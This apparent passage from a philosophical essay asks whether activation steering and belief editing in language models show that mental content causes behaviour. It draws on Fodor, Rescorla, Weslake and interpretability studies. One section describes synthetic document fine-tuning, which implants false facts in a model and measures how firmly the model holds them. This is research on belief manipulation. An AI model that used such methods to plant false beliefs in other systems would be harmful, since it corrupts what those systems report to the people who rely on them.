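This is a bigger problem for content than Baumgartner's objection that nobody could run the experiment, because here someone can run it and content makes no difference.

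An interventionist could reject G as a variable. If any variable is allowed, we can always define one as "whatever about the state leads to this effect", and it will beat every other candidate cause. The same reasoning would imply that hunger never makes people eat. Interventionists therefore need limits on which variables a causal model may contain, and Weslake regards finding them as unfinished work. This objection is weak for the toy network, because G is a plain inequality that anyone could write down without knowing the answers. In a large model that answers many questions, though, the boundaries might be so complicated that nobody could describe them except by what lies on either side.

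A text's probability and how widely people believe it can both vary independently of whether it is true. Under this rule, if a truth vector changes those as well, adding it isn't an intervention on truth. Marks and Tegmark's use of negated statements can be understood as an attempt to avoid this problem.

### When the vector does not fix the content

So far V has guaranteed C because the network's history and surroundings stayed the same. If those change, wide content can change too. For example, the two Milton networks had identical activations but different histories, so their states were arguably about different bridges.

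The table compares the cases.

| Change | Vector | Content | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer "Rome is in Spain" with (1, 1, −4) | changes | changes | "no" becomes "yes" |
| Put "Rome is in Italy" into French | changes | same | "yes" both times |
| Change narrow content but not the vector | same | cannot change | no such case |
| Replace a Milton network's history with its twin's | same | changes to the other bridge | "yes" both times |
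| Steer a Milton network and keep its history | changes | changes | can change |

The third and fourth rows form a dilemma. If the vector determines the content, researchers can't change the content while holding the vector constant, so they can't isolate what the content adds. If the vector doesn't determine the content, they can run this test, but the content adds nothing to the vector's effect on behavior.

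Most defenders of mental causation can't just choose narrow content. Weslake points out that many theories that distinguish mental properties from physical ones also make mental properties depend on more than the state that produces the behavior. If that state (V) doesn't guarantee the content (C), one model can include both, and in that model C has no effect on the behavior (B).

Weslake replies that, according to interventionism, a variable is a cause if it is a cause in at least one model. He describes a model that leaves out V but includes C, B and H, where H is the facts outside the system that help fix its content. If the researcher keeps H constant, she can change C only by changing V, and then the answer may change, as in the last row of the table. So wide content counts as a cause, even though it has no effect in the model that includes V.

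This argument has a gap. Weslake's amended conditions apply to every model that contains the intervention, the content and the answer. If content is wide, one of those models also contains V, and in that model the researcher's choice affects the answer through V without going through C. Read literally, the conditions therefore seem to disqualify the intervention his reply needs. The reply works if the conditions apply only within the model that leaves V out, but then whether the intervention qualifies depends largely on which variables someone leaves out.

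Weslake himself finds a related weakness, which he credits to Michael Rescorla. Suppose a shop assistant adding prices on a calculator presses 2 + 3, and the display shows 5. What the numbers represent depends both on what happens inside the calculator and on how she uses it. If she starts treating them as dollars instead of euros, they represent something else, but the display still shows 5. If she keeps treating them as euros but presses 4 instead of 3, the calculator's state represents a different price, and the display shows 6.

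This has the same structure as the last two rows of the table. By the same reasoning, representing four euros would be a cause of the calculator's output of 6. Rescorla and Weslake both think that's wrong, because the meanings of its states don't cause its output.

We can't solve this by rejecting every case with the same structure. A match lights when someone strikes it in air, and changing the other gases in the air while keeping the oxygen constant would make no difference. Yet Weslake counts the presence of air as a cause of the match's lighting. He concludes that interventionists still have to explain why minds are like the air and not like the calculator.

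### Rescorla's defense of content

Rescorla offers an explanation of that kind in *Bayesian Models*, an interview with 3:16 AM. He traces the whole difficulty to the premise that computation responds to syntax, the formal properties of symbols, and not to what the symbols represent. He thinks this premise is so close to epiphenomenalism that anyone who accepts it has little room to avoid that view. He calls the premise a dogma and rejects it, whereas Harbecke and Shagrir accept it and look for a role for content elsewhere.

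His argument depends on where a system's content comes from. Content is derived if outside observers assign it, as the shop assistant does with her calculator. It is original if the system helps generate it, perhaps along with evolution or the system's causal history. Rescorla's thoughts about water are about water partly because of how they work with his other mental states and how he interacts with the world, and no observer had to interpret them that way.

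In a system with derived content, an observer can change what a state means by reinterpreting it, without changing the computation. Rescorla infers that the content is causally irrelevant. In a system with original content, the content is too closely tied to the computation to be changed this way. Suppose someone manipulates Rescorla into wanting orange juice instead of water. The manipulation has to change the representation in his head, and he will then act differently. At least some interventions on the content change the behavior, so he concludes that the content is causally relevant.

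In the interview, though, Rescorla seems to apply a different standard to each kind of system. He counts the calculator's content as irrelevant because one way of changing it makes no difference to behavior, but a person's content as relevant because one way of changing it does. The calculator also passes the test he uses for people, since pressing 4 instead of 3 changes both what its state represents and what it displays. And if thoughts have wide content, people fail the test he uses for the calculator, because replacing the water in someone's history with XYZ would change what she thinks about without changing what she does. The distinction between original and derived content may well be important, but it needs support beyond these two tests.

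As part of his solution in *The Causal Relevance of Content to Computation*, Rescorla also rejects the idea that computers must operate on purely formal symbols. The usual mathematical model of a computer is the Turing machine, which writes and erases symbols in memory locations. Rescorla points out that its definition leaves almost entirely open what the symbols are, and doesn't require us to sort them by shape or other formal features. We could sort them by what they represent, so that representing water is part of what makes a symbol the symbol it is. He calls such representations "semantically permeated". If mental representations are like this, there may be no separate, purely formal state that does all the causing.

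Rescorla is right about the definition, but his point helps less with a transformer, because its engineers specified its operations in numbers. Even if we call (2, 1, 2) "the state that represents Rome as being in Italy", someone who knows only the numbers can calculate the answer. His case is stronger for human perception and navigation, where he thinks the science describes representations and nothing like Fodor's formal symbols.

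It's also unclear which side of his distinction a language model falls on. He gives digital computers as the standard example of derived content, but sets aside the possibility of a really sophisticated robot. Engineers decide which patterns of charge stand for which numbers, so the numerical content is derived. But training, rather than an engineer's decision, produced the direction in the residual stream that separates true statements from false ones, and researchers found it later. A shop assistant can make her calculator's numbers stand for dollars by deciding that they do, but a researcher who declared that a truth direction stood for something unrelated would probably be wrong. This is some reason to think that the content, if there is any, isn't simply assigned from outside.

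### Explaining without the mechanism

Rescorla's 2018 account of psychological explanation is less ambitious and may be more useful for steering. He holds that psychologists explain an outcome when they identify factors and describe how intervening on those factors would change it, even if they don't describe a mechanism. Similarly, a physicist can explain a gas's pressure by its temperature, volume and quantity without tracking any molecules.

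One of his examples is motion perception. In some successful theories, the visual system assumes that objects probably move slowly, which explains several illusions at once. When researchers weaken this assumption, moving patterns look faster. According to 3:16 AM, this is a causal explanation even though the theory gives no detail about how neurons turn the assumption into an estimate of speed.

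The models tuned for Bayesian updating fit this pattern fairly well, since inserting a different belief changed their recommendations to match. With a generalization that links many beliefs to many recommendations, we can predict much more about what would happen if things were different than we can with a single switch from "FALSE" to "TRUE".

But a variable can be useful in explanation and still have rivals. In the motion experiments, neuroscientists may one day find a property of neurons that predicts the estimates better than the assumption about slow speeds does. Researchers can inspect every activation and weight in a language model from the start, so such rivals are much easier to find there.

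### The price of counting steering as evidence

On Baumgartner's reading of Woodward's original conditions, steering can provide evidence only about the effects of vectors, not of content. Under the amended conditions, it can be evidence that content causes answers if the network's internal state fixes the content and the experimenter holds constant whatever can vary independently of that content. Extending this to wide content requires a further principle that counts such content as a cause in minds but not in calculators, and no interventionist has yet offered one that Weslake finds sufficient.

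Anyone who accepts the amended version gives up the idea that content contributes something of its own. Saying that the content caused the answer then means that the answer depends on the content in a way that experimenters can use. Kim objected in 1998 that pointing to such dependences only reaffirms our belief in mental causation and doesn't explain how it is possible. The objection has less force for a transformer, because the arithmetic explains why the dependences hold. But this explanation involves only numbers, so a content epiphenomenalist can accept every row of the table and still deny that the content is a cause.

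Narrow content isn't true or false by itself. If steering shows only that narrow content causes behavior, it doesn't show that a belief about a particular bridge caused anything.

Another test uses Woodward's condition that an intervention must have the same effect however the experimenter carries it out, which Weslake calls realisation independence. A researcher could put a model into states with the same content using vectors from different languages, paraphrases or subjects, and check whether the answers agree. The toy network would fail because of the German sentence. Weslake doubts that all causes have to meet this condition, since replacing air with pure nitrogen puts out a flame but removing only the nitrogen doesn't. Even so, if a model passed, we would have a better reason to mention the content when explaining its answers.

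Finally, the amended theory limits how we may define content. Variables in a causal model must be able to vary independently, so it must be possible for C to be present when B is "no". If representing Rome as being in Italy just means being in a state that makes the model answer "yes" when asked whether Rome is in Italy, C can't be present without that answer, and so can't cause it. This is Block's problem about dormitive pills in interventionist terms. A researcher can avoid it by using other questions to identify the state. She could find the states in which the model predicts Italian on the station signs and names Italy's head of government, then test whether putting the model into one of them changes its answer about where Rome is.

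## What did Fodor require of beliefs as causes, and does steering meet it?

Fodor required a belief's effects to make sense given what the belief represents. Suppose that steering a model to treat "Rome is in France" as true also made it refuse every question about cheese. A careful intervention could show that the state caused the refusals, but it would be odd to call that state a belief about Rome, because Rome's location has nothing to do with cheese.

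### Three conditions on beliefs

In *The Persistence of the Attitudes* (1987), the first chapter of *Psychosemantics*, Fodor stipulates that a psychological theory accepts beliefs and desires only if it includes states that meet three conditions:

1. We can evaluate them semantically. Beliefs are true or false, and desires are fulfilled or frustrated.
2. They have causal powers.
3. The generalizations people rely on when they explain behavior by beliefs and desires are largely true of them.

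Hamlet's belief that his uncle killed his father meets the first condition because it is true or false depending on whether his uncle did it. Under the second condition, Fodor expects events in the world to cause beliefs, and beliefs to cause behavior and other beliefs.

Fodor's third condition, the tracking requirement, is the first to concern content. Causal relations among attitudes must follow the semantic relations among their contents. For example, Hamlet believes that somebody killed his father because he believes that Claudius did. Fodor explains this with the generalization that, other things being equal, anyone who believes that a particular person did something also believes that somebody did it. The belief about Claudius causes the more general belief and entails it.

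Fodor was using narrow content at the time to deal with Twin Earth. In *Staving Off Catastrophe*, Jones, Mulaire and Stich (1991) suspect that states sorted by narrow content meet neither the first of these conditions nor the third. They point out that Fodor described wide content as the kind we can evaluate semantically.

They are more helpful about another complaint, that nobody can say what a narrow content is. They suggest brackets, so that someone believes that [water is wet] if she believes that water is wet or is a physical duplicate of someone who does. In the same way, both Milton networks could believe [the bridge opened in 1962]. The brackets let us talk about what the networks share, but they don't make it true or false.

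### How symbols can follow meanings

Fodor accepted the formality condition, so he had to explain why a process that doesn't depend on meaning would produce thoughts whose meanings fit together, and he took his explanation from logic.

A proof procedure is a set of rules for deriving new sentences from old ones by their shape alone. Imagine a program with a single rule: if its memory contains some string X and also the string "if X then Y", it adds Y. Its memory contains two sentences:

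- the bridge is closed
- if the bridge is closed then the ferry is running

The program compares characters, finds a match and adds "the ferry is running". It would do the same with nonsense words. But if the two original sentences are true, the new one must be true too, because "if X then Y" is false whenever X is true and Y is false. Each step preserves truth, so a chain of a thousand steps does too.

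As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)* explains, Fodor held that mental representations are structured much like sentences, with a syntax and with meanings built up from the meanings of their parts. On his view, the syntax of these representations causes each step in thinking, and the results still fit what the representations mean.

A purely formal rule can still be a bad one. Suppose the program added X whenever its memory contained Y and "if X then Y". From "the ferry is running" and "if the bridge is closed, then the ferry is running", it would conclude that the bridge is closed, although the ferry may run every day. So the proof procedure shows that a formal process can meet the tracking requirement, but something else has to explain why a particular process does. A programmer chose the ferry program's rule, whereas a language model would have to develop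 a process that meets the requirement through training, which rewards accurate prediction of the text, including any bad arguments in it.

A network's structure may also be a problem. In *Connectionism and Eliminativism*, Ramsey and colleagues argue that ordinary talk of belief requires separate states that can affect behavior on one occasion and not on another. Suppose Inspector Clouseau believes that the train is out of service and that the hotel is closed, and either belief could lead him to conclude that the butler did it. If his beliefs were stored in a network that spreads all its information over the same weights, they argue, there would be no fact about which one he used.

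Steering offers a possible way to look for such a fact. If changing the model's state about the train changes its conclusion, but a similar change to its state about the hotel does not, the two states had different causal roles. But their argument was mainly about stored beliefs, and steering changes only the activations during one run.

### Causes covered by hedged laws

If syntax does the causing at every step, content may still seem to play no causal role. Fodor answered this objection in *Making Mind Matter More* (1989). On his account, a property of an event is causally responsible for an effect if a causal law connects that property with effects of that kind. Suppose it is a law that people who want something, and believe they can get it by reaching, will reach. Then Ann's desire for coffee is causally responsible for her reach. Her neurons are the mechanism by which the law operates,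 so their causal role doesn't rule out that of her desire.

This generalization has exceptions, since Ann won't reach if she has just fallen asleep. Fodor replied that it can still be a law, because almost no science outside basic physics has laws without exceptions. His example in *The Persistence of the Attitudes* is that a meandering river erodes its outside bank. That won't happen if the river freezes or someone lines the bank with concrete, and geologists can't list every such exception in geological terms.

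Fodor takes the law to mean that a river erodes its outside bank wherever the idealizations of geology hold. This is a stronger claim than the one a critic might see in it, that rivers erode their outside banks unless they don't. In the 1989 paper he argued that hedged laws are enough for causal responsibility, because the cause is sufficient for the effect when the right conditions hold.

These laws also group events that the laws of physics do not group together. For example, a burnt child avoids the fire, but the movements that count as avoiding it depend on where the child and the fire are.

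In a 1991 exchange with Fodor, Stephen Schiffer questioned whether anyone could say what makes a psychological law true when the law is supposed to hold only if other things are equal. This matters in practice because, if a steered language model gives the wrong answer about the Colosseum, a defender of such a law can always say that other things weren't equal. That defense is fair only if she can name what went wrong, as an electrician can trace a circuit's failure to oxidized terminals.

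The account also assumes that we can already tell causal laws from other regularities. Wherever fires burn near wax, smoke regularly accompanies melting. Fodor can say that no causal law connects the two, but this relies on the notion of a causal law to separate causes from things that merely accompany them. A content epiphenomenalist thinks content accompanies behavior without causing it, so she won't accept a law about content as causal without further argument. Block's dormitive pills raise a similar problem, since "dormitive pills cause sleep" looks like a good law unless Fodor excludes statements that are true by definition.

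Fodor's standard is easier for content to meet than List and Menzies's. One law might connect the content that Rome is in Italy with the answer "yes", while another connects a region of activation space with the same answer. On Fodor's account, both properties would then be responsible for the answer. But there does have to be a law that involves the content, and one successful edit is not much evidence for such a law.

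### Keeping computation in step with content

In *The Elm and the Expert* (1994), Fodor gave up narrow content. He now took content to be information, which consists in relations between internal states and things in the world. But he still thought that mental processes respond only to syntax. Brook and Stainton (1997), in *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation*, reconstruct an argument that these two views can't both be right:

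1. If mental states have content and computation implements them, then some computational condition must be sufficient for having a given content.
2. Content is a relation to things outside the system.
3. If content is such a relation, no computational condition is sufficient for it, because computational conditions are internal.

Fodor compared the demand to expecting that having ears guarantees having siblings. He rejected the first premise because he thought psychology needs only a reliable connection between computational states and contents, in this world and in worlds with similar laws. The connection can have exceptions if they are rare and unsystematic.

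Brook and Stainton then restate the argument with reliability in place of sufficiency, because content and computational state do not always match. Oedipus thinks that he is marrying Jocasta but not that he is marrying his mother. Both thoughts concern the same woman, so on Fodor's theory they have the same content, but they are different computational states. Twin Earth is the opposite case, in which one computational state has two contents. Fodor answered that confusions like Oedipus's must be rare, because practical reasoning would otherwise be useless, and that no Twin Earth exists or could easily have existed.

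Fodor had promised more than this. He said that some mechanism keeps computation matched to content, much as the police, by stopping counterfeiters, ensure that things that look like dollar bills usually are dollar bills. Brook and Stainton object that he gives reasons why we don't need a mechanism instead of describing one. They add that even if every symbol had the right content, the relations among symbols might not match the relations among their contents. Fodor raises this problem at the start of the book and, they say, never returns to it.

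Training is an obvious candidate for the mechanism in a language model, because it changes weights that lead to bad predictions. Fodor wanted a mechanism that is still at work, as the police are, so he excluded evolution and would presumably exclude training that has ended. That seems too strict, because a mechanism's effects can last after it stops, just as a good clock stays close to the right time for weeks after someone sets it.

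Whether a steered state has its usual content also depends on which version of the theory we choose. On what Brook and Stainton call the causal version, a particular state gets its content from whatever caused it. On the nomic version, which Fodor prefers, its content depends on what would cause states of that kind. A steered state lacks its usual cause, so only the nomic version clearly gives it the usual content.

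The nomic version has a drawback, however. Brook and Stainton point out that Oscar and his twin would both say "water" in the presence of either liquid, so on this version their thoughts have the same content. By the same reasoning, the two Milton networks would also have the same content.

### An entailment test for steering

A researcher can test the tracking requirement by giving a model the statement "Rome is in France" and steering it toward "true" at the end of that statement. She stops steering before asking a series of questions, because adding the vector while the model processed them would push "Rome is not in France" toward "true" as well.

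The table compares the answers of a model that treats the statement as true with those of a model in which the vector only makes the word "True" more likely.

| Question | Treats the statement as true | Only favors the word "True" |
|---|---|---|
| True or false: Rome is in France | True | True |
| True or false: Rome is not in France | False | True |
| True or false: Rome is in France and Oslo is in Norway | True | True |
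| True or false: Rome is in France and Oslo is in Spain | False | True |
| Which country is the Colosseum in? | France | Italy |

Most steering experiments use the question in the first row. That question and the conjunction about Norway can't be used to distinguish the two models, but the negation, the conjunction about Spain and the question about the Colosseum can.

Probabilities make the test more exact. Suppose that after steering, the model gives a probability of 0.9 to "Rome is in France" and 0.95 to "The Colosseum is in Rome". For any two statements A and B,

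P(A and B) ≥ P(A) + P(B) − 1

so the model should give at least 0.9 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.85 to both being true. If both are true, the Colosseum is in France, so that statement should also get at least 0.85. "Rome is not in France" should get 0.1. A model that gives 0.05 to the Colosseum's being in France has not followed the consequences of the new belief.

The model could avoid this inconsistency by giving up the claim that the Colosseum is in Rome. That would be strange but coherent, so the researcher has to measure the model's other beliefs after steering and score the answers together. She also needs to watch for cases like Oedipus's. If steering makes a model treat "Mark Twain was Canadian" as true, its failure to call Samuel Clemens Canadian counts against it only if it also represents Twain and Clemens as the same man.

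People don't draw every consequence of what they believe, either. Bogdan (1989), in *Does Semantics Run the Psyche?*, argues that a thought's content alone rarely determines its effects. For example, someone listening to a conversation acts on what is new and important to her, and she would not have acted on the same information if she had already known it. Bogdan accepts that meaning drives the simplest inferences, such as inferring Q from P and "P entails Q", but considers these exceptional.

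Fodor could reply that news is important to a listener because of how it relates to her other beliefs and desires, which also have contents. Bogdan's example still gives researchers a reason to ask about each consequence directly, because a model's output may leave out the Colosseum's new location only because it wasn't relevant to the prompt.

If Fodor's informational atomism is right, the test avoids one kind of circularity. On that view, what a concept represents depends on its connection with the world, not on its connections with other concepts. A state could then represent Rome even if the model drew no conclusions from it, so which conclusions the model draws would remain to be discovered. Jacob (2020), in *Coping with informational atomism*, objects that atomism deprives content of the causal role it should have in psychological explanation. This tension is real, because the less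 a concept's content has to do with inference, the less it seems to explain which inferences a thinker makes.

A model that passed would meet the tracking requirement much better than one that only said "True". A content epiphenomenalist could still compare it to the ferry program, in which the shapes of the strings explain every step. To answer this objection, Fodor needs his claim that laws about content are causal laws.

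### When truth passes for validity

An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not the premises or the conclusion are true. For example, "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; so some dogs are cats" is valid, given that there are canines, although its conclusion is false. The conclusion of "No dogs are cats; no canines are cats; so some dogs are canines" is true, but the argument is invalid because the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. A system whose states track content should not classify an argument as valid just because it represents the conclusion as true.

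In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) tested ten models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on 1,280 syllogisms like these. They call a conclusion plausible if it is true in the real world. The table shows the percentage of syllogisms that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct classified correctly when it had to answer immediately.

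| Argument | Plausible conclusion | Implausible conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0 | 60.9 |
| Invalid | 67.5 | 98.0 |

The model did 39.1 points better on valid arguments when the conclusion was plausible, and 30.5 points better on invalid ones when it was implausible. Bertolazzi and colleagues average the two differences to get a "content effect" of 0.348. A value of 0 would mean that plausibility had no effect on the judgments, and a value of 1 would mean that it fully determined them. All ten models showed some effect, ranging from 0.063 to 0.418.

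The researchers then looked for the cause inside the models. They built a validity vector by taking the difference between the mean activations, just before the answer, for arguments the model called valid and for those it called invalid. They built a plausibility vector in the same way from single statements the model called true or false. In the later layers, adding or subtracting either vector could reverse nearly all of the judgments used to build it.

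The two vectors also pointed in similar directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones, was roughly 0.5 to 0.64 in the two models that Bertolazzi and colleagues examined most closely. For comparison, they built vectors from two other binary tasks, judging whether a request was harmless and whether one term was broader than another. The similarity of these vectors to the validity vector was between −0.17 and 0.13.

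Then they used each vector on the other task. Adding the plausibility vector while a model judged an argument's validity could change its answer from "invalid" to "valid", and adding the validity vector could change its judgments about whether a statement was true. In nine of the ten models, a swapped vector could reverse more than three quarters of the answers at one or more layers. In the smallest Qwen3 model, it reversed about half at the best layers.

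This is a failure of tracking, because the steered models treat an argument as if the truth of its conclusion made it valid. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, those with more similar vectors tended to have larger content effects, so this similarity may help explain the bias models show without steering.

Another explanation is that both vectors represent something like approval. The comparison tasks can't rule this out, because "true" and "valid" both endorse what the model has just read, while "harmless" and "broader" don't. The vectors also came from the last position before the answer, where the activations may already encode the answer. If so, exchanging the vectors would show that the two tasks share a representation of "yes", not that the model confuses truth with validity.

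A further result counts somewhat against this explanation. The researchers subtracted the average activations for the plausibility task from those for the validity task and added 1.5 times the difference while Qwen2.5-32B judged arguments. The model's accuracy barely changed, from 81.6 to 82.2 percent, but its mistakes depended much less on whether the conclusion was true, with the content effect falling from 0.348 to 0.072. The researchers searched through layers and strengths to find an edit that worked this well.

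The models also did much better when they reasoned step by step before answering. The content effect in Qwen2.5-32B fell to 0.096, although the validity and plausibility vectors remained about as similar to each other. Writing out the steps may have let the models follow the form of the argument more closely, as a proof procedure does.

People also often accept invalid arguments when the conclusions are believable, as Evans, Barston and Pollard found in experiments published in 1983. Psychologists call this belief bias, and they don't conclude from it that people have no beliefs. Fodor required only that the generalizations be largely true, so one systematic failure doesn't disqualify a language model from having beliefs either. But the failure does mean that researchers can't assume a truth vector changes only what the model takes to be true.

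Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest that the confusion comes from training, because most valid arguments in ordinary text also have true premises. If so, the models learned a rule that works well for predicting text but doesn't distinguish truth from validity.

### Do implanted beliefs spread?

Researchers can also give a model a false belief by changing its weights. In synthetic document fine-tuning, one language model writes news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat a false claim as true, and researchers train another model on them. Unlike steering, this training changes how the model processes every later prompt.

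*Believe It or Not* (2025) examines how deeply models believe facts implanted in this way. In one test, models rated how likely documents were to be synthetic. After training, the models rated synthetic documents about their own implanted fact as more realistic than the original model did. The new belief could explain this, since an article that assumes something false looks less suspicious to a reader who thinks it is true. But the models had also been trained on documents of that kind, which might have seemed more realistic just because they were familiar.

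The same work found that the original Llama model rated many of the documents as highly synthetic but still changed its beliefs when trained on them. A person who thought an article was made up would usually not believe it. Fine-tuning seems to produce the belief without relying on the model's judgment of the evidence. Steering bypasses that judgment too, so in both cases the tracking requirement applies mainly to what happens after the belief forms.

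*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) compares fine-tuned beliefs with beliefs that depend on the prompt. For the fine-tuned beliefs, the researchers trained 25 models, each on 10,000 documents about a single false fact. For the prompt-dependent beliefs, they trained a model on a few hundred documents per fact, with the fact in the system prompt, so that it would learn to believe whatever facts appeared there. This worked better than prompting the original model, but the beliefs gave way more easily than the fine-tuned ones when a user argued against them over several turns.

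A rational believer changes her mind when she hears a good argument, so a model is not always at fault for giving up the fact when challenged. But giving it up whenever anyone objects is a problem, because the belief would then have few stable effects.

A belief that spreads after fine-tuning may not have spread by inference. Ten thousand documents that assume Rome is in France would probably mention that the Colosseum is in France, so the model could learn the consequence directly. To rule this out, researchers need to test consequences that the documents never mention. A truth vector built from sentences about other cities contains nothing about the Colosseum. If steering with it changed the model's answer about the Colosseum, inference would be a more likely explanation.

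The activation result that comes closest to meeting the tracking requirement is from the models tuned for Bayesian updating, whose recommendations followed the inserted belief. The transfer of Marks and Tegmark's edits to new subjects shows that the vector works on other statements, but the requirement concerns what follows from a single statement once the model treats it as true.

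## Does steering rewrite a state that later steps use, or only push the answer?

A bookkeeper who wants a spreadsheet to show a higher total can change one of the entries or type a new number over the total. Changing an entry affects every formula that uses it, including any she adds later, while typing over the total changes nothing else. Someone who saw only the total couldn't tell which she had done.

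A steering vector could change a model's answer by rewriting a state that later computation uses, or by making some outputs more likely whatever state the model is in. The entailment test helps to distinguish these, but its results depend on what else the model believes. In simpler tasks, such as tracking the state of a puzzle or predicting coin flips, researchers can calculate exactly what should follow from a changed belief.

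### Steering as a change of odds

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) makes the best case that steering changes beliefs. They treat a model as having a degree of belief in a hypothesis. In their account, examples in the prompt are evidence for the hypothesis, and steering changes how probable it is before any evidence.

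Their equation applies Bayes' rule to odds. The odds on a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, and evidence multiplies them. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Here m is the strength of steering and N is the number of examples. The constant b is the log odds with no steering and no examples, a is how much each unit of steering adds, and γ is how much the examples count. The exponent makes each example count less than the one before. The researchers estimate a, b, γ and α from the model's behavior.

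Suppose a = 2, b = −4, γ = 0.5 and α = 0.5. After 16 examples, the unsteered log odds are −4 + 0.5 × 4 = −2, which is a probability of 12 percent. One unit of steering raises the log odds to 0, or 50 percent. Without steering, the model would need 64 examples to reach 50 percent.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five personas, including a narcissist and someone who believes that life has no meaning. They showed the model up to 128 answers that matched the persona, then asked whether it would say various statements. The equation's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's probabilities for steering strengths that had not been used to fit it. It also predicted how many examples the model needed before the persona's answers became more likely than not, with a correlation of 0.97.

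The persona's answer was "Yes" for half the statements and "No" for the other half. A vector that only made "Yes" more likely would have helped on one half and hurt on the other, so these results rule out the simplest kind of bias.

These results don't rule out subtler ways of pushing the answer. The equation uses one number for both the model's belief in the persona and its probability of giving the persona's answer. Anything that added a constant to the log odds of that answer would produce the same curves, whether or not it changed a belief. In the plain-language summary of its 2026 conference version, *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* describes steering as a nudge to the model's prior tendency toward a behavior, and a tendency need not be a belief.

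The fit also holds only within a limited range of steering strengths and only for averages over many prompts. To distinguish a changed belief from a changed tendency to answer, researchers need a task in which the two lead to different answers.

### Editing a hidden bit

If you give a square card a quarter turn and then flip it over, it ends up half a turn away from where it would be if you had flipped it first and then given it the same turn. So to know how the card lies, you have to track the order of the moves as well as their number.

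In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on two puzzles of this kind. The first has the same structure as the card, and the second, based on a mathematical system called the quaternion group, has slightly different rules. Each puzzle has eight states, and each state has a visible part, which depends only on how often each move has occurred, and a hidden bit, 0 or 1, which depends on the order of the moves.

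The model learned to write down the state after every move. The researchers then edited it as follows:

1. They gave the model a correct record of the states so far, ending with a hidden bit of, say, 1.
2. At the token for that bit, they added the difference between the model's average activations for a hidden bit of 0 and for a hidden bit of 1. They confined the edit to 16 of the residual stream's 3,584 dimensions. The text still said 1.
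3. They gave the model the next move and recorded which hidden bit it predicted.

The researchers scored only cases in which the edited and original states should lead to different bits. The model's prediction matched the edited state 80 percent of the time in the quaternion puzzle and 91 percent in the card puzzle. When they instead edited 16 random dimensions, or 16 perpendicular to the chosen ones, the match rate was about 2 percent, because the model continued from the original state.

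This result alone could still be a bias, since the vector might push the model toward a particular next bit. The researchers therefore ran a "move-swap" control, keeping the edit but changing the next move. Suppose they edit the hidden bit from 1 to 0, and that one possible next move leaves the bit alone while another reverses it.

| Next move | No edit | Model uses the edited bit | Vector only pushes toward 0 |
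|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the bit alone | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reverses the bit | 0 | 1 | 0 |

We can't tell from the first move whether steering wrote a state or only pushed the answer toward 0, but we can tell from the second. In the quaternion puzzle, the model gave the bit required by the actual move 57 percentage points more often than the bit required by the alternative move. In the card puzzle, the difference was 68 points.

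The edit might also have carried over an answer from the source of its activations. To check this, the researchers took the activations from a single real occurrence of the new state, in a run where a different move came next and led to the opposite bit. If the model were copying that run's answer, it would have given that bit. Instead, its answer matched the current move 80 percent of the time in the quaternion puzzle and 90 percent in the card puzzle, and matched the old run the rest of the time.

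The results were at least as strong in Mistral-7B, a model from another developer, where the prediction matched the edited state 93 and 94 percent of the time. The change also lasted when the Qwen model wrote its own record of the card puzzle. The record stayed consistent with the edited state about 86 percent of the time at each of the next three steps, and the final answer did so 85 percent of the time. In the quaternion puzzle, the first step after the edit matched the edited state only 66 percent of the time, below the 70 percent the researchers had set as a pass.

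A known rule determines what should follow from each state, and the model followed that rule from the edited state under different moves. This is strong evidence for the use claim, that later computation uses the changed state as its supposed content requires, but it doesn't settle the content claim.

The models had also learned to depend on such a state. Shih and colleagues tried the same edit on an untrained model and on one trained on the same puzzles to write only final answers. In both, the edit did no better than chance. Yet a probe could read the current hidden bit perfectly in all three models, because the bit was written in the text at that position. Training the model to write out each state seems to have made it use the bit in its computation.

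### States that several operations share

There is some evidence that ordinary language models have reusable states without this special training. Suppose a program stores two numbers, x and y. In one run x is 5 and y is 2, and in another x is 5 and y is 9. A model asked for x should say 5 in both runs, but if the next instruction copies y into x, the right answers become 2 and 9. So a model can give the same answer from two different states.

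In *Hidden APIs in Language Models*, Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026) used this idea to look for states that several later operations read. They recorded a model's activations before choosing what to ask it next, then compared its responses to many possible questions. The tasks involved networks of relations, simple programs and chains of reasoning.

They fitted several compressed versions of the activations. One used a single code for every later operation, another used a separate code for each, and the others mixed or distributed the information. All predicted the later responses about equally well, but the single code had the shortest description. In Qwen2.5-1.5B it needed 1.29 nats (a unit of information, like bits), compared with 1.51 for the next shortest. In Llama-3-8B the figures were 1.19 and 1.48. So the argument for a shared state rests partly on preferring the shorter description.

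Ma and colleagues also moved the shared code from one run into another. This produced the intended change 91 percent of the time and left 88 percent of unrelated items unchanged. Blocking the paths that seemed to carry the code removed 75 percent of the effect, while blocking similar control paths removed 15 percent. A vector that only pushed one answer would be unlikely to leave so many unrelated items unchanged.

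In a test on 16 small networks of known design, the method classified 14 correctly, but it wrongly found a shared state in one of the 12 networks without one. That false positive rate of 8 percent exceeded the preset limit of 5 percent. The tasks were also highly structured, so the results may not extend to ordinary conversation.

### Vectors far larger than natural changes

If models have states that later steps use, an ordinary steering vector might change them. Shih and colleagues tested this with function vectors, which researchers make by averaging the outputs of a few attention heads while a model performs a task. Adding such a vector can make the model perform the task on a prompt that doesn't demonstrate it.

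In the quaternion puzzle, steering with vectors built this way produced the intended next bit 64 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for the edit to the hidden bit. But the vectors were more than twice as large as that edit and pointed in a rather different direction, with at most 13 percent of their squared length in the 16 dimensions that the researchers had identified. The two edits therefore had similar success but very different immediate effects inside the model, though later layers might still have converted one into the other.

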